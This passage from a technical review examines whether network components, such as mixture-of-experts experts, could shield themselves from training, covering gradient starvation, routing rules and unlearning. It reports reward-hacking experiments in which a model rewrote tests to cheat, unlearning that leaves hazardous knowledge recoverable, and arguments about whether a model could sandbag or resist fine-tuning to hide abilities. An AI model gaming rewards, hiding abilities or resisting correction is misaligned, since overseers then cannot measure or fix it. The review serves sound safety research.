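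Lin and colleagues also followed the process in a much simpler case, using data that a mixture of two kinds of logistic regression can fit but no single one can. Under pure joint training, 14 of 24 eight-member ensembles had members stuck in the wrong orientation after a standard run, and nine still did after a run five times as long. The stuck members misclassified 45% of the training examples, compared with 25% for correctly oriented ones. The stuck members' share was below 0.01 on 94% of the examples they misclassified. With λ = 0.01, all 24 ensembles reached the right arrangement within a twentieth of the standard run.

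Lin and colleagues point out that this is a different failure from learner collusion. Collusion should produce a good fit to the training data that doesn't generalise, but in their run with the language model Qwen3-4B, pure joint training ended with the worst joint loss of six settings even on the training data. Starvation can't explain every failure of joint training, though. Jeffares and colleagues show that if an ensemble averages its members' scores before the softmax, every member receives exactly the same gradient on its scores. Joint training does badly there too, even though no member is starved.

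### Networks that predict their own uncertainty

A network can also reduce its own gradient without involving other members. Some networks output a variance *v* alongside a prediction *m*, to indicate how far off the prediction may be. For a Gaussian distribution, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$L = \frac{\log v}{2} + \frac{(t-m)^2}{2v}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \frac{m-t}{v}$$

The gradient on the prediction *m* is the error divided by the predicted variance *v*, so a larger *v* means a smaller correction. For a fixed error, the loss is lowest when *v* equals the squared error, so training pushes the network to raise *v* whenever it is below that value. If the error is 2, raising *v* from 1 to 4 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.19 and cuts the gradient on *m* from 2 to 0.5.

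The reduction is useful when the errors come from noise in the data, because it stops unpredictable examples from dominating the fit. But early in training, a large error may only mean that the network has not yet learned that part of the data. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) identifies the resulting loop, in which regions that the network fits badly at first receive less and less weight in the loss, and training settles too early on a poor fit. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the variance depends on the input.) The paper suggests that this is the main reason many practitioners prefer a constant variance.

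The paper's remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's gradient by $v^\beta$, which turns the gradient on *m* into $(m-t)/v^{1-\beta}$. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and setting β = 1 gives *m* the same gradient as half the squared error would. The paper recommends β = 0.5 as a starting point in most cases. The table shows the size of the gradient on *m* once *v* has adjusted to the squared error.

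| Error | Variance | Original loss | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The original loss gives the weakest corrections to the worst predictions, while setting β = 0.5 makes the corrections equally strong for every example.

This is real shielding by the network's own output. In an ordinary blend, a component can reduce its gradient only by losing influence over the output. By contrast, the variance *v* scales down the gradient here without changing the prediction *m*, so anyone who uses *m* without looking at *v* still gives it full weight. However, a high variance marks the prediction as unreliable, and the loss is higher than it would be with a smaller error. With the best variance for each, an error of 2 gives a loss of 1.19 and an error of 0.1 gives −1.80.

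The network can't extend the protection much further by exaggerating its uncertainty. If it outputs a variance of 400 for an error of 2, the gradient on *m* falls to 0.005, but the loss rises to 3.0. If the network outputs log *v*, as many do, the gradient on that output is 0.495, so training pushes the exaggerated variance down about 100 times as hard as it corrects the prediction. The exaggeration would last only if the parameters that set the variance were far harder to change than those that set the prediction. The toy model of strategic failure has the same weakness.

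An ordinary language model has no output that scales its own gradient, because it is trained on the probabilities it gives to tokens. The mechanism matters mainly for regression and for generative models with Gaussian outputs.

### When another part already fits the data

A network can also starve some of its parts of gradient by solving the task with others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this. It shows that when one feature is always present in the inputs and another only sometimes, the frequent feature slows down the learning of the rarer one.

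A classifier with two classes illustrates the cause. Let *z* be the score in favour of the right class. The gradient on *z* has size $1/(1+e^{z})$, which is 0.5 when *z* = 0 and 0.007 when *z* = 5. If one feature alone has brought *z* to 5 on an example, every other feature receives just over 1% of the gradient it received from that example at the start. The feature learned first receives no more than the others, but it is already enough to classify the example correctly.

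*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the training data can lead a network to ignore one of its inputs. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line was enough, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not change this, and neither did weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training), a different architecture or the Adam optimiser. The network no longer needed the vertical coordinate to separate the training examples, although that coordinate might have helped on new data.

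Ward, Hu and colleagues tried to use a similar effect in a 2026 preprint, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They wanted to train language models with a flawed reward without teaching them reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developer did not intend. They added two adapters, called RETAIN and FORGET, to a frozen model. A monitor flagged some of the hacks. Flagged attempts updated only the FORGET adapter, at double strength, while all other attempts updated both. After training, the researchers deleted the FORGET adapter.

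Hacks that the monitor misses also update the RETAIN adapter, so that adapter could learn to hack too. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answers. With both adapters active, up to 38% of its attempts used the kind of hack that the monitor could detect. Without the FORGET adapter, it hacked on only 1.6% of attempts. When the researchers let every attempt update both adapters and then deleted one, the rate was about 22%.

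Ward and colleagues suggest that the FORGET adapter may reduce the updates that undetected hacks make to the RETAIN adapter. The loss applies to the model with both adapters, so if the FORGET adapter already makes a hack likely, another example of it produces a smaller update. For a single rewarded choice with probability *p*, the gradient on its combined score is proportional to 1 − *p*. If the FORGET adapter has raised *p* from 0.05 to 0.95, this gradient is 19 times smaller for the same reward. Ward and colleagues also propose an effect called absorption, in which an undetected hack strengthens features that already exist in the FORGET adapter instead of creating new ones in the RETAIN adapter.

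Neither effect has been measured directly. Neither is needed to explain the arithmetic experiment, because the model had already found a hack that worked, so the undetectable kinds never became common. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of recorded coding sessions, so its own behaviour could not change the data. About 44% of the sessions that could update both adapters contained hacks. After Ward and colleagues deleted the FORGET adapter, the model hacked on none of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to, compared with about 80% without the routing. Something clearly limited what the RETAIN adapter learned, although they trained only one model per method.

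A FORGET adapter that was trained first and then frozen worked less well, which suggests that its existing behaviour does not fully explain the protection. The evidence for absorption is also weak, because gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the adapters in exploratory tests. The protection depends on how far the FORGET adapter generalises. In one small test environment, Ward and colleagues swapped the hacks the monitor could detect with those it could not, and the final model then hacked about 60% of the time.

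Even if one adapter did deprive the other of gradient, this would do little to protect the first from deletion. The FORGET adapter held nearly all of the unwanted behaviour, so deleting it removed that behaviour from the model. Deleting an adapter that held all of a useful skill would harm the model more, and Ward and colleagues mention that some of the skill at the intended task may end up in the FORGET adapter and be lost with it.

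### Errors that the loss penalises but barely corrects

In all of these cases, the loss permits the smaller gradient, but it clearly penalises what is left in place in only two of them, the confidently wrong ensemble member and the poor prediction with a high variance. In the other cases, members whose errors cancel already satisfy the joint loss, a feature learned first fits the training examples, and the FORGET adapter's hacks earn reward.

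In the example with eight members, one of which is right, the joint loss is 2.08. It would fall to 1.39 if one more member switched to the right answer. Yet the gradient for each wrong member is almost zero, so training on that question barely changes it, and because the weights are fixed, it keeps an eighth of the weight. Corrections on other questions can still change its answer to this one.

Neither exception shows a component protecting particular content. The mechanism preserves whatever error is present, and the component needs no information about its training. The remedies also work as expected for a side effect of the loss. Adding a little individual loss freed the stuck ensemble members, and no member in these experiments is reported to have found another way to avoid correction. A strategic network with a variance output would have to raise its variance only on inputs where training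 would otherwise alter something it was preserving, and keep doing so against the gradient that lowers an exaggerated variance.

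## Whether components survive training meant to change them

The training that left some ensemble members confidently wrong did not target any particular behaviour. Self-protection would matter more when a developer trains a model to change something specific, such as a dangerous ability or a piece of knowledge. Some content in mixtures of experts survives such training, although the experts that hold it do not counteract the training. Researchers who have tried to build resistance into a network have had much less success.

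### Experts that receive no gradient

An expert outside the top *k* gets no task gradient, so any behavior it would show only on inputs missing from training can persist. Weight decay may still shrink its weights. AdamW uses "decoupled" decay, which multiplies every weight at each step by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay rate. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.99999. The table shows how much of an idle expert remains if the learning rate stays constant.

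| Steps without gradient | Size of the weights | Size of the expert's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% |

The last column applies to an expert made of two matrices with a ReLU between them (a unit that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero). Both matrices shrink by the same factor, so the output shrinks by the square of that factor. The expert still computes the same function, but at a smaller scale.

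NVIDIA's example configuration for training a mixture-of-experts model uses the same weight decay rate and peak learning rate over 500,000 steps, with the learning rate falling to a tenth of its peak. An expert that stayed idle throughout would end with its weights at about 14% of their original size and its output at about 2% of its original size.

Weight decay also affects experts that are used often during training. The gradient offsets decay in parameters that matter for the training inputs, but not in those that matter only for inputs absent from training. Over a long run, decay therefore erodes what the expert learned about the absent inputs, to the extent that separate parameters store it.

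Weight decay can shrink an expert's weights even when the expert receives a gradient. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 60 billion and 180 billion parameters with 768 experts, eight of which ran per token. In the lower layers, the experts' weights shrank to less than a tenth of their initial size. The loss and load-balancing figures looked normal, but switching off every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality.

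Jin and colleagues trace much of the shrinkage to epsilon, a small constant that AdamW adds to the recent size of the gradients before dividing the step by it. Its usual value is 10<sup>−8</sup>. Suppose a weight of 0.02 receives steady gradients of 10<sup>−11</sup>. Epsilon then cuts the optimiser's step to about 0.001 times the learning rate, while a decay rate of 0.1 shrinks the weight by 0.002 times the learning rate. AdamW's rescaling usually restores the step size of a component with small gradients, but it no longer helps when the gradients are this small.

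A much smaller epsilon kept the experts at a normal size, but the model's task performance did not improve accordingly. A temporary extra loss on an early layer worked better. It trained that layer on a prediction task that later layers could not solve in its place, and using it for 4,000 of 135,000 steps prevented the collapse and improved test scores. The experts that faded without this loss did so even though they received almost no correction.

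### What training code does with idle experts

Whether an idle expert decays depends on whether its parameters have a gradient of zero or no gradient. In PyTorch, optimisers take a step when the gradient is zero but skip a parameter that has no gradient, according to the reference page for *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*. By default, a parameter that backpropagation did not reach has no gradient.

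If the optimizer skips an expert, the expert's weights don't change. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) notes that if the expert's gradient is zero instead, weight decay and momentum (a running average of past gradients) still apply. An example in the forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* makes the same distinction for Adam. The effect of momentum is brief. If each step keeps 90% of the previous average, a common setting, the leftover movement adds up to about nine ordinary steps.

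Whether weight decay shrinks an expert that receives no tokens depends on how the code stores the experts. If each expert has its own parameter tensors (arrays of numbers), an idle expert has no gradient, and PyTorch skips it when updating the weights. A mixture-of-experts module in the repository of MindSpore, another framework, skips idle experts when it computes the outputs, but it appears to store the matching matrices of several experts in one shared tensor. Backpropagation would then give the idle experts' portion a gradient of zero, and a standard optimiser would decay it along with the rest.

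By contrast, the optimiser in *ExpertMuon-Compass* (Vaidya, Vinod and colleagues, 2026) leaves an expert's weights and momentum unchanged in any step where the expert receives no tokens. An idle expert's weights could therefore shrink in one codebase and stay unchanged in another. Jin and colleagues also list the handling of gradient buffers in Megatron, NVIDIA's training framework, among the factors that can change what experts learn.

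In a balanced mixture, few experts go a whole step without tokens. The 60-billion-parameter runs by Jin and colleagues used about three million tokens per step, an average of about 33,000 per expert. The skip rule therefore matters mainly after a routing collapse. It does not protect unused behaviour inside an expert that is active on other inputs.

### Unlearning that redirects questions

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied four standard unlearning methods to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that runs eight of 128 experts in each layer. They also tested one method on the smaller Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat. All four combine a loss that disrupts the model on a "forget set" with a loss that preserves its behaviour on a "retain set".

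Training can lower the combined loss by changing the experts that hold the knowledge or by routing questions about it to other experts. Zhu and colleagues argue that changing the routing is easier because one small matrix controls every expert in a layer. They also observed larger gradients on the router than on the experts.

The overlap in routing is the number of experts the model selected both before and after unlearning, divided by the number it selected at either time. On retained data in the larger model, this score fell from 1 to between 0.21 and 0.45. With eight experts per token, roughly three to five of the original eight remained.

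That measure covers only text the model was supposed to keep handling normally. To test the knowledge it was supposed to lose, Zhu and colleagues took questions about hazardous cybersecurity whose routing had changed, and forced the unlearned model to answer them using its original experts. It scored 37%, compared with 26% under its new routing and 25% for guessing among the four options. The original experts had therefore kept at least some of the knowledge.

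Changes in routing produced this outcome, with no protective mechanism needed in the experts themselves. The unlearning loss changed the router, and changes in earlier layers altered the vectors that later routers received. The experts with the knowledge then handled fewer of the questions that would have led training to correct them. They also lost their influence on the answers to those questions, as the link between influence and exposure predicts. The surviving knowledge becomes dangerous if someone restores the old routing or elicits it another way.

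*SEUF* (2024) had already reported the shift in routing and called the result "fake unlearning". It also found that the shift persists when the router's weights are frozen, because the router's input still changes. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this. Freezing the router raised the stability score only from 0.43 to 0.57 and left accuracy on general knowledge about as low as without the freeze. SEUF's remedy penalises changes to the router and trains only the expert most involved in the unwanted knowledge, so the other experts stay uncorrected.

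GRIP restricts the router's updates more strictly, letting the router's vector for an expert change only in directions that keep the expert's score the same on retained inputs that used it. The score may rise on other retained inputs, but not enough to bring the expert into the top *k*.

For example, if the only retained input that used an expert has the vector (1, 0), training can change only the second number in the expert's stored vector. If a question to be forgotten has the vector (0.8, 0.6), its score for that expert can still rise or fall, but only through the second number. In the real model, an expert's retained inputs typically span about 50 of 2,048 dimensions, so training can still change the stored vector in the other 2,000 or so. The evidence that GRIP stops the redirection is therefore mainly experimental.

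| | Accuracy after unlearning | With the original experts forced | With five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 26% | 37% | 38% |
| SEUF | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| GRIP | 24% | 27% | 28% |

The last column shows that an outsider could recover about as much knowledge through the prompt alone, without touching the router.

With GRIP, the stability score on retained data was at least 0.94. One standard method had cut accuracy on general knowledge from about 70% to 35%, but with GRIP it was 65%. The constraint lengthened training by 71%, and a faster variant that repairs the router after unlearning lengthened it by 21%. Stable routing alone was not enough. When Zhu and colleagues kept the constraint but updated only one expert, forcing the model to use its original experts recovered seven percentage points instead of three.

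Weight decay would not have removed the leftover knowledge. At the settings Zhu and colleagues used, their longest run, 10,000 steps, would shrink an idle expert's weights by only 0.3%. Attackers can also use the locality of experts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues showed in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) that planted behaviour can sit in selected experts.

### Networks built to resist fine-tuning

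Knowledge can survive training either because the training changes other parts of the network or because the network resists the change. Research on tamper resistance tries to build models whose safeguards survive further training, for instance after a developer has published the weights, and it gives some idea of how hard resistance is. The post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses results from this research to argue that current models would struggle to resist fine-tuning on their own.

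The post describes a developer who wants to measure a model's dangerous abilities before deciding whether to deploy it. The model might hide an ability by answering badly. If the developer has questions with known answers, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on some of them should elicit the ability, and a test on the rest should reveal it. To keep the ability hidden, the model would have to make the fine-tuning fail.

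Any such strategy has to be encoded in the model's weights, so the question in the post is how hard it is to find weights that resist fine-tuning. Researchers have searched for them directly with TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard remains after the attack. The researchers control the data, the optimiser and every parameter, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the protection.

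A model trying to protect itself could affect only its own activations and outputs, and developers could produce the same effects by setting the weights. If developers can't find weights that resist further training, a model should fail too, because it has less control. This reasoning holds even if such weights exist, as long as they are very hard to find. Ordinary safeguards are also fragile. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals, and even harmless fine-tuning can destabilise its safeguards.

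The post lists several caveats. Tamper-resistance methods usually start from a model that has finished its main training, whereas a model with its own objective might emerge earlier. Current methods may also be poor. Finally, the argument assumes a model of about human ability, not one far more intelligent than the researchers.

The first caveat has some experimental support. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose pretraining data was filtered and which appear to withstand more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested. But if the filtering worked, these models never learned the unwanted material, so fine-tuning has to teach it almost from scratch. A model that hides an ability already has it, and a component that defends an objective must also preserve something already present. According to the post, filtering data also may not be a valid way to create a model with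 its own objective. The result therefore shows that early training can have lasting effects, but not that a network could use such training to protect content it already holds.

The comparison also assumes that both searches have equally hard goals. A tamper-resistant model has to withstand attackers who choose their own data and settings, while a model hiding an ability may have to withstand only one fine-tuning run. If that run lasts fewer than several hundred steps, protection like TAR's could be enough. The argument is more convincing for long runs and for a single expert, which controls much less of the computation than the whole model does.

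A commenter argued, from intuition rather than proof, that gradient descent should be reversible because it may approximate Bayesian learning, in which suitable counterevidence can undo any change caused by earlier evidence. Another commenter doubted this and said that gradient descent with momentum resembles a cooling material, which can settle into a state it cannot leave.

The first commenter also raised backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. A developer who does not know the trigger might find it impractical to remove one. But a backdoor can survive in the same way as an expert's unused behaviour, without the network resisting any update that reaches it.

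The post's argument covers only supervised fine-tuning on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data, so it can influence what it learns. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) distinguishes this from gradient hacking.

### Defences that change the gradient

Developers can also reduce what a network learns from bad data by changing the gradient during training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) studies two methods for doing this. It tests them mainly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers that give it an "evil" persona. In preventative steering, the developer adds a fixed vector to one layer's activations, in the direction that makes the model express the trait. Inoculation prompting instead uses a prompt that elicits the trait. The developer removes the vector or prompt after training.

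A language model rated the trait at 92 on a scale from 0 to 100 after training without a defence, 33 after steering and 32 after inoculation. The protection was not very selective, because with a version of the data written entirely in capitals, both methods also blocked about half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals.

Grant and colleagues then measured whether the training signal pushed the activations toward the trait or away from it, using the cosine between the signal and the trait direction. A positive cosine means the signal pushes toward the trait. The cosine was 0.0122 without a defence, −0.0214 with steering and 0.0023 with inoculation. Steering reversed the signal because the added vector already supplied more of the trait than fitting the data required, so training acted to reduce the excess.

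The researchers controlled this direction during one pass through the data, with neither defence in place, to test whether it matters. Forcing the signal to push away from the trait cut the rating from 90 to 0.5. Forcing it toward the trait on normal data raised the rating from 0 to 98, but also made the answers much less coherent.

Removing the signal along this direction had almost no effect by itself, so inoculation cannot work just by bringing the signal close to zero. Removing it during steering weakened the defence but did not eliminate it. Steering shifted the signal away from the trait in all nine trait-model combinations the study compares, but larger shifts did not reliably produce a stronger defence.

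A component might in principle supply such a vector itself, but training could then change the vector's strength, ε. Write *v* for the vector and *h<sub>t</sub>* for the activations at token *t*. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}\cdot v$$

When steering reverses the training signal overall, this sum is positive, so gradient descent would lower ε. Grant and colleagues used a strength of 2 in their main runs, while the loss before training was lowest at about 0.75. A trainable vector would therefore start to shrink toward a strength that protects much less. Even at a strength of 1, the trait's rating after training was 63. As in the toy model of strategic failure, the protection would last only if training changed its source unusually slowly.

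Preventative steering also works against traits a model already has. After a model that had already acquired the persona was trained further on the same kind of data, its rating was 61 points lower with steering than without it. Inoculation with the study's standard set of three prompts lowered the rating by less than one point.

The opposite arrangement would be more useful for self-protection. If one part of a network supplied good behaviour during training, the loss would put less pressure on a bad trait elsewhere. The trait could reappear once that part switched off. But in the experiments, the developer chose the vector, held it fixed and removed it at the right time. A network would have to do all this itself, using some signal that distinguishes training from use.

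## What routed models in use allow

How much an expert could control its own weight depends on the model's routing rule. Developers of large open models publish their routing rules, and most of these rules give an expert far less control than it has in the toy model of strategic failure.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Moonshot AI has since announced a larger model, Kimi K3, and the model card *Kimi K3* lists its parameters. The last column gives the share of tokens each expert would receive if the router distributed them evenly.

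| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts | Experts run per token | Average share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |

The model in *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, is similar. It has 256 experts, and 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters are active.

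### One layer, step by step

The simplest router reads only the vector that the layer receives for the current token, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains. DeepSeek-V4 uses such a router in most layers and keeps much of the design of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of tiny bilingual language models, writes out a layer of the V3 type in full:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector *x* by its matrix, which gives each expert a raw score *h<sub>i</sub>*.
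2. A fixed function turns the raw score into a positive score *s<sub>i</sub>*. V3 uses the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
3. The layer adds a bias *b<sub>i</sub>* to each score and runs the *k* experts with the highest sums.
4. Each selected expert's coefficient is its score *without* the bias, divided by the sum of the selected experts' scores.
5. The layer adds up the weighted outputs, plus the output of a shared expert that runs on every token.

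The choice in step 3 has no gradient. The task gradient reaches the router only through the coefficients in step 4. Write *y* for the blend of the routed experts' outputs and *s′<sub>i</sub>* for the slope of the score function at *h<sub>i</sub>*. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = g_i \,\frac{s'_i}{s_i}\; d\cdot(f_i - y)$$

This is the softmax formula with one extra factor. For the sigmoid, the factor is 1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*, so training barely changes a score that is close to 1. At a raw score of 10, the factor is about 0.00005. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the sigmoid with the square root of log(1 + *e<sup>h</sup>*), which gives a factor of 0.05 at the same raw score. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps the sigmoid and adds a small penalty to stop raw scores from saturating. Saturation could hold an expert's coefficient in place for a while, but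 the expert's output would still receive the full *g<sub>i</sub>d*.

### Balancing through the loss

The older way to balance the load adds a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_i f_i P_i$$

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f<sub>i</sub>* (in this formula only) is the fraction of tokens that run expert *i*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the average probability that the router gives it. The fraction comes from counting, so it has no gradient, and the term works only through the probabilities. If the router gives expert *i* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* on one of *T* tokens, that token contributes

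$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial h_i} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\; p_i \Big(f_i - \sum_j f_j\, p_j\Big)$$

Suppose a model has four experts, runs one per token, and sends them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of tokens. For a token whose routing probabilities match those loads, the gradient is +0.50α on the busy expert's score and −0.17α on each of the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers the busy expert's score and raises the rest. The formula doesn't include any expert's output, so the change is the same however well the busy expert performs.

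The balancing term's push is also limited. With α = 0.01, a common value, it is 0.005 on the busy expert's score, half the size of the task gradient in the earlier example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An expert that lowers the loss enough can keep its excess load indefinitely despite the balancing term.

According to *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, the term's gradient can conflict with the task gradient and distort the training of both the router and the experts. Hua and colleagues add that the term pushes tokens toward the boundaries between experts, where a small change in a token's vector is enough to switch its assignment. An earlier component that influenced routing through its output, on purpose or not, would need to change such a token's vector less to switch its expert.

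### Balancing by counting

DeepSeek-V4 relies mainly on the bias in step 3. After each training step, the training code compares the number of tokens *n<sub>i</sub>* that each expert received with the average $\bar n$ and applies

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar n - n_i)$$

An expert's bias falls by *u* if the expert is overloaded and rises by *u* if it is underloaded. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes a controller that sets the bias using only routing statistics. Backpropagation does not update the bias, so a component cannot shift it by raising or lowering the loss.

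DeepSeek-V4 sets *u*, the amount a bias changes per step, to 0.001. If one expert's score is 0.5 higher than another's and only the higher-scoring expert's bias changes, it takes about 500 steps to cancel the lead in expert selection. If the other expert is underloaded, its bias rises at the same time and 250 steps are enough. V4-Flash processes 75.5 million tokens per step for most of its training, so 500 steps cover about 38 billion tokens, or 0.12% of the run's 32 trillion.

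Sigmoid scores differ by less than 1, so 1,000 steps of overload will cancel any lead. The V4 score has no upper limit. Raw scores of 10 and 0 become 3.16 and 0.83, a lead that would take about 2,330 steps to cancel. To keep an expert overloaded throughout the run, the router would have to increase the lead by 0.001 at every step, to more than 400 by the end. Unlike the balancing loss, the bias keeps accumulating until the load changes.

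But the bias governs only which experts run. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the bias has made them equally likely to run. On a token that runs just these two, their coefficients are still 0.69 and 0.31. If the bias lifts an expert with a score of 0.05 into a group of six where the other five score 0.8, its coefficient is only about 0.012. It counts as fully loaded but gets just over 1% of the influence and the error signal. An expert can therefore be close to starvation even when token counts are balanced.

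Several developers have changed the rule. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) replaces the fixed step with one that depends on the size of the imbalance and is smoothed over time, because fixed steps are hypothesized to make training unstable. Kimi K3 uses a method called Quantile Balancing, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says this method follows the distribution of the scores directly and so reacts faster than DeepSeek's fixed step. With a faster rule, an expert that gains a lead has less time to benefit from it.

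Beam's developers do the opposite late in training. They hold *u* at 0.001 during warm-up and then lower it to zero along a cosine curve, because they consider constant updates harmful once routing has largely settled. In a run with 100,000 steps after warm-up, the last 10,000 could together move a bias by only about 0.08. A lead of 0.5 that arose that late would mostly survive, unless Beam's additional balancing loss removed it. That loss acts within each sequence and has five times the weight that DeepSeek-V4 uses (0.0005 against 0.0001). Li points out that V3 already combined the bias with a weak loss of this kind, so the common description of V3 as free of balancing losses is inaccurate.

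### Guaranteed traffic for poor experts

Neither method inspects what an expert computes. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) states that the biases "track frequency, not accuracy". An expert in a balanced layer could therefore keep its share of the traffic without failing on purpose, however bad its outputs were.

However, the tokens an expert processes also produce gradients that correct it. In a balanced V4-Flash layer, the average expert processes about 1.8 million tokens per step, and each token contributes a gradient scaled by the expert's coefficient. The optimiser then makes up for much of the scaling. DeepSeek-V4 trains most of its parameters with Muon, which takes steps of about equal size in the independent directions of a weight matrix, and it rescales every update matrix to the same overall magnitude. If the code applies this to each expert's matrices separately, an expert whose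 coefficients are always near 0.01 moves about as far per step as one with coefficients near 0.5. If an expert has a few high-coefficient tokens, they would still dominate the direction of its step.

Teng, Li and Wen (2026) argue in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* that equal traffic does not produce equally good experts. Experts that the router ranks lower receive weaker task updates and can remain noticeably worse, which matters when the router sends them a token by mistake. To correct this, the researchers give more weight to losses on tokens that poorly performing experts processed. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven tasks was 67.7% with this method, 66.3% with an ordinary balancing loss and 64.3% with the bias rule. When the researchers forced tokens to middle-ranked experts, the extra loss was 4.3% lower with their method than with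 ordinary training.

The method reverses the toy model by giving a failing expert more correction instead of more weight in the mixture. Teng and colleagues attribute each token's loss to experts in proportion to each expert's coefficient times the size of its output. An expert could therefore lower its share of the loss by producing smaller outputs, though this would also lower its influence. Backpropagation treats the attribution as a constant, so training does not reward an expert for shrinking its outputs to reduce that share.

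Some balancing rules do less to ensure that each expert receives input. Li notes that developers may care mainly about the load on each device, since unequal loads waste hardware. If several experts share a device, one can be idle while another is busy without upsetting the balance. A rule that counts over a very large batch also allows an expert to receive nothing from some kinds of text, provided it receives enough from others. Training then doesn't correct what the expert would do on the missing kinds of text, and the model doesn't use that behavior as long as the routing stays the same.

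### Other ways to choose experts

The table compares the main designs. "Token choice" means that the router picks experts for each token, as in all the layers above.

| Design | What sets the coefficient | Does the task gradient reach it? | What an expert could do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice with balancing loss | Learned router | Yes, for experts that run | Gain weight by lowering the loss, against a limited push toward equal loads |
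| Token choice with counted bias | Learned router, with the bias affecting only who runs | Yes for the coefficient, no for the bias | Gain weight on its tokens, but not keep an excess load |
| Expert choice | Learned router, but each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens | Yes, for the chosen tokens | Affect which tokens it gets, not how many |
| Hashed routing | A fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts | Not for the choice | Nothing to the choice |
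| Shared expert | Usually a constant of 1 | There is nothing to train | Nothing |
| Router fitted to the inputs | A statistical model of the token vectors | No | Change it only indirectly, through the vectors |
| Self-selecting experts | The expert's own activations | Yes, into the expert's parameters | Raise it directly |

Under expert choice, tokens compete for places in each expert, instead of experts competing for tokens. Every expert's quota is filled, so no expert is idle, but a token can end up with many experts or none. Hua and colleagues also note that expert choice violates the causal order of language modelling, since later tokens can affect which experts process an earlier one.

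DeepSeek-V4 uses hashed routing in its first three mixture layers. The word or word fragment alone determines which experts run, so no expert can gain or lose tokens there, and an early lead cannot grow into routing collapse. An expert that performs badly still receives the same tokens, along with the corrections from all of them.

A shared expert with a constant coefficient of 1 has the most influence in its layer and the most exposure to training. The router cannot starve it of gradient. The shared expert could starve the routed experts by fitting the data first, as in the earlier cases of gradient starvation, but training could still change the shared expert itself. Beam doesn't use shared experts.

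Hua and colleagues propose a router that fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the token vectors and sends each cluster to particular experts, without learning from the task loss. They designed it to end the loop in which strong experts attract more tokens. It would also defeat the strategy in the toy model, because an expert's failures would produce no gradient on the router. But for the same reason, it would not take tokens away from an expert that was simply bad.

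### Experts that select themselves

*Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes the router. Each expert multiplies the token's vector by its own small matrix, W<sub>down</sub>, to get a low-dimensional internal vector, and the layer uses that vector's norm as the expert's score. The *k* experts with the largest norms finish their computation, and the others stop. A softmax over the norms gives the coefficients of the experts that finish.

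An expert of this kind can change its coefficient without changing its output. The internal vector passes through a second matrix, W<sub>up</sub>. If W<sub>down</sub> doubles and W<sub>up</sub> halves, their product and the expert's output stay the same, but the score doubles. If two selected experts both have internal vectors of length 3, their coefficients are equal. Doubling one length to 6 changes the coefficients to 0.95 and 0.05.

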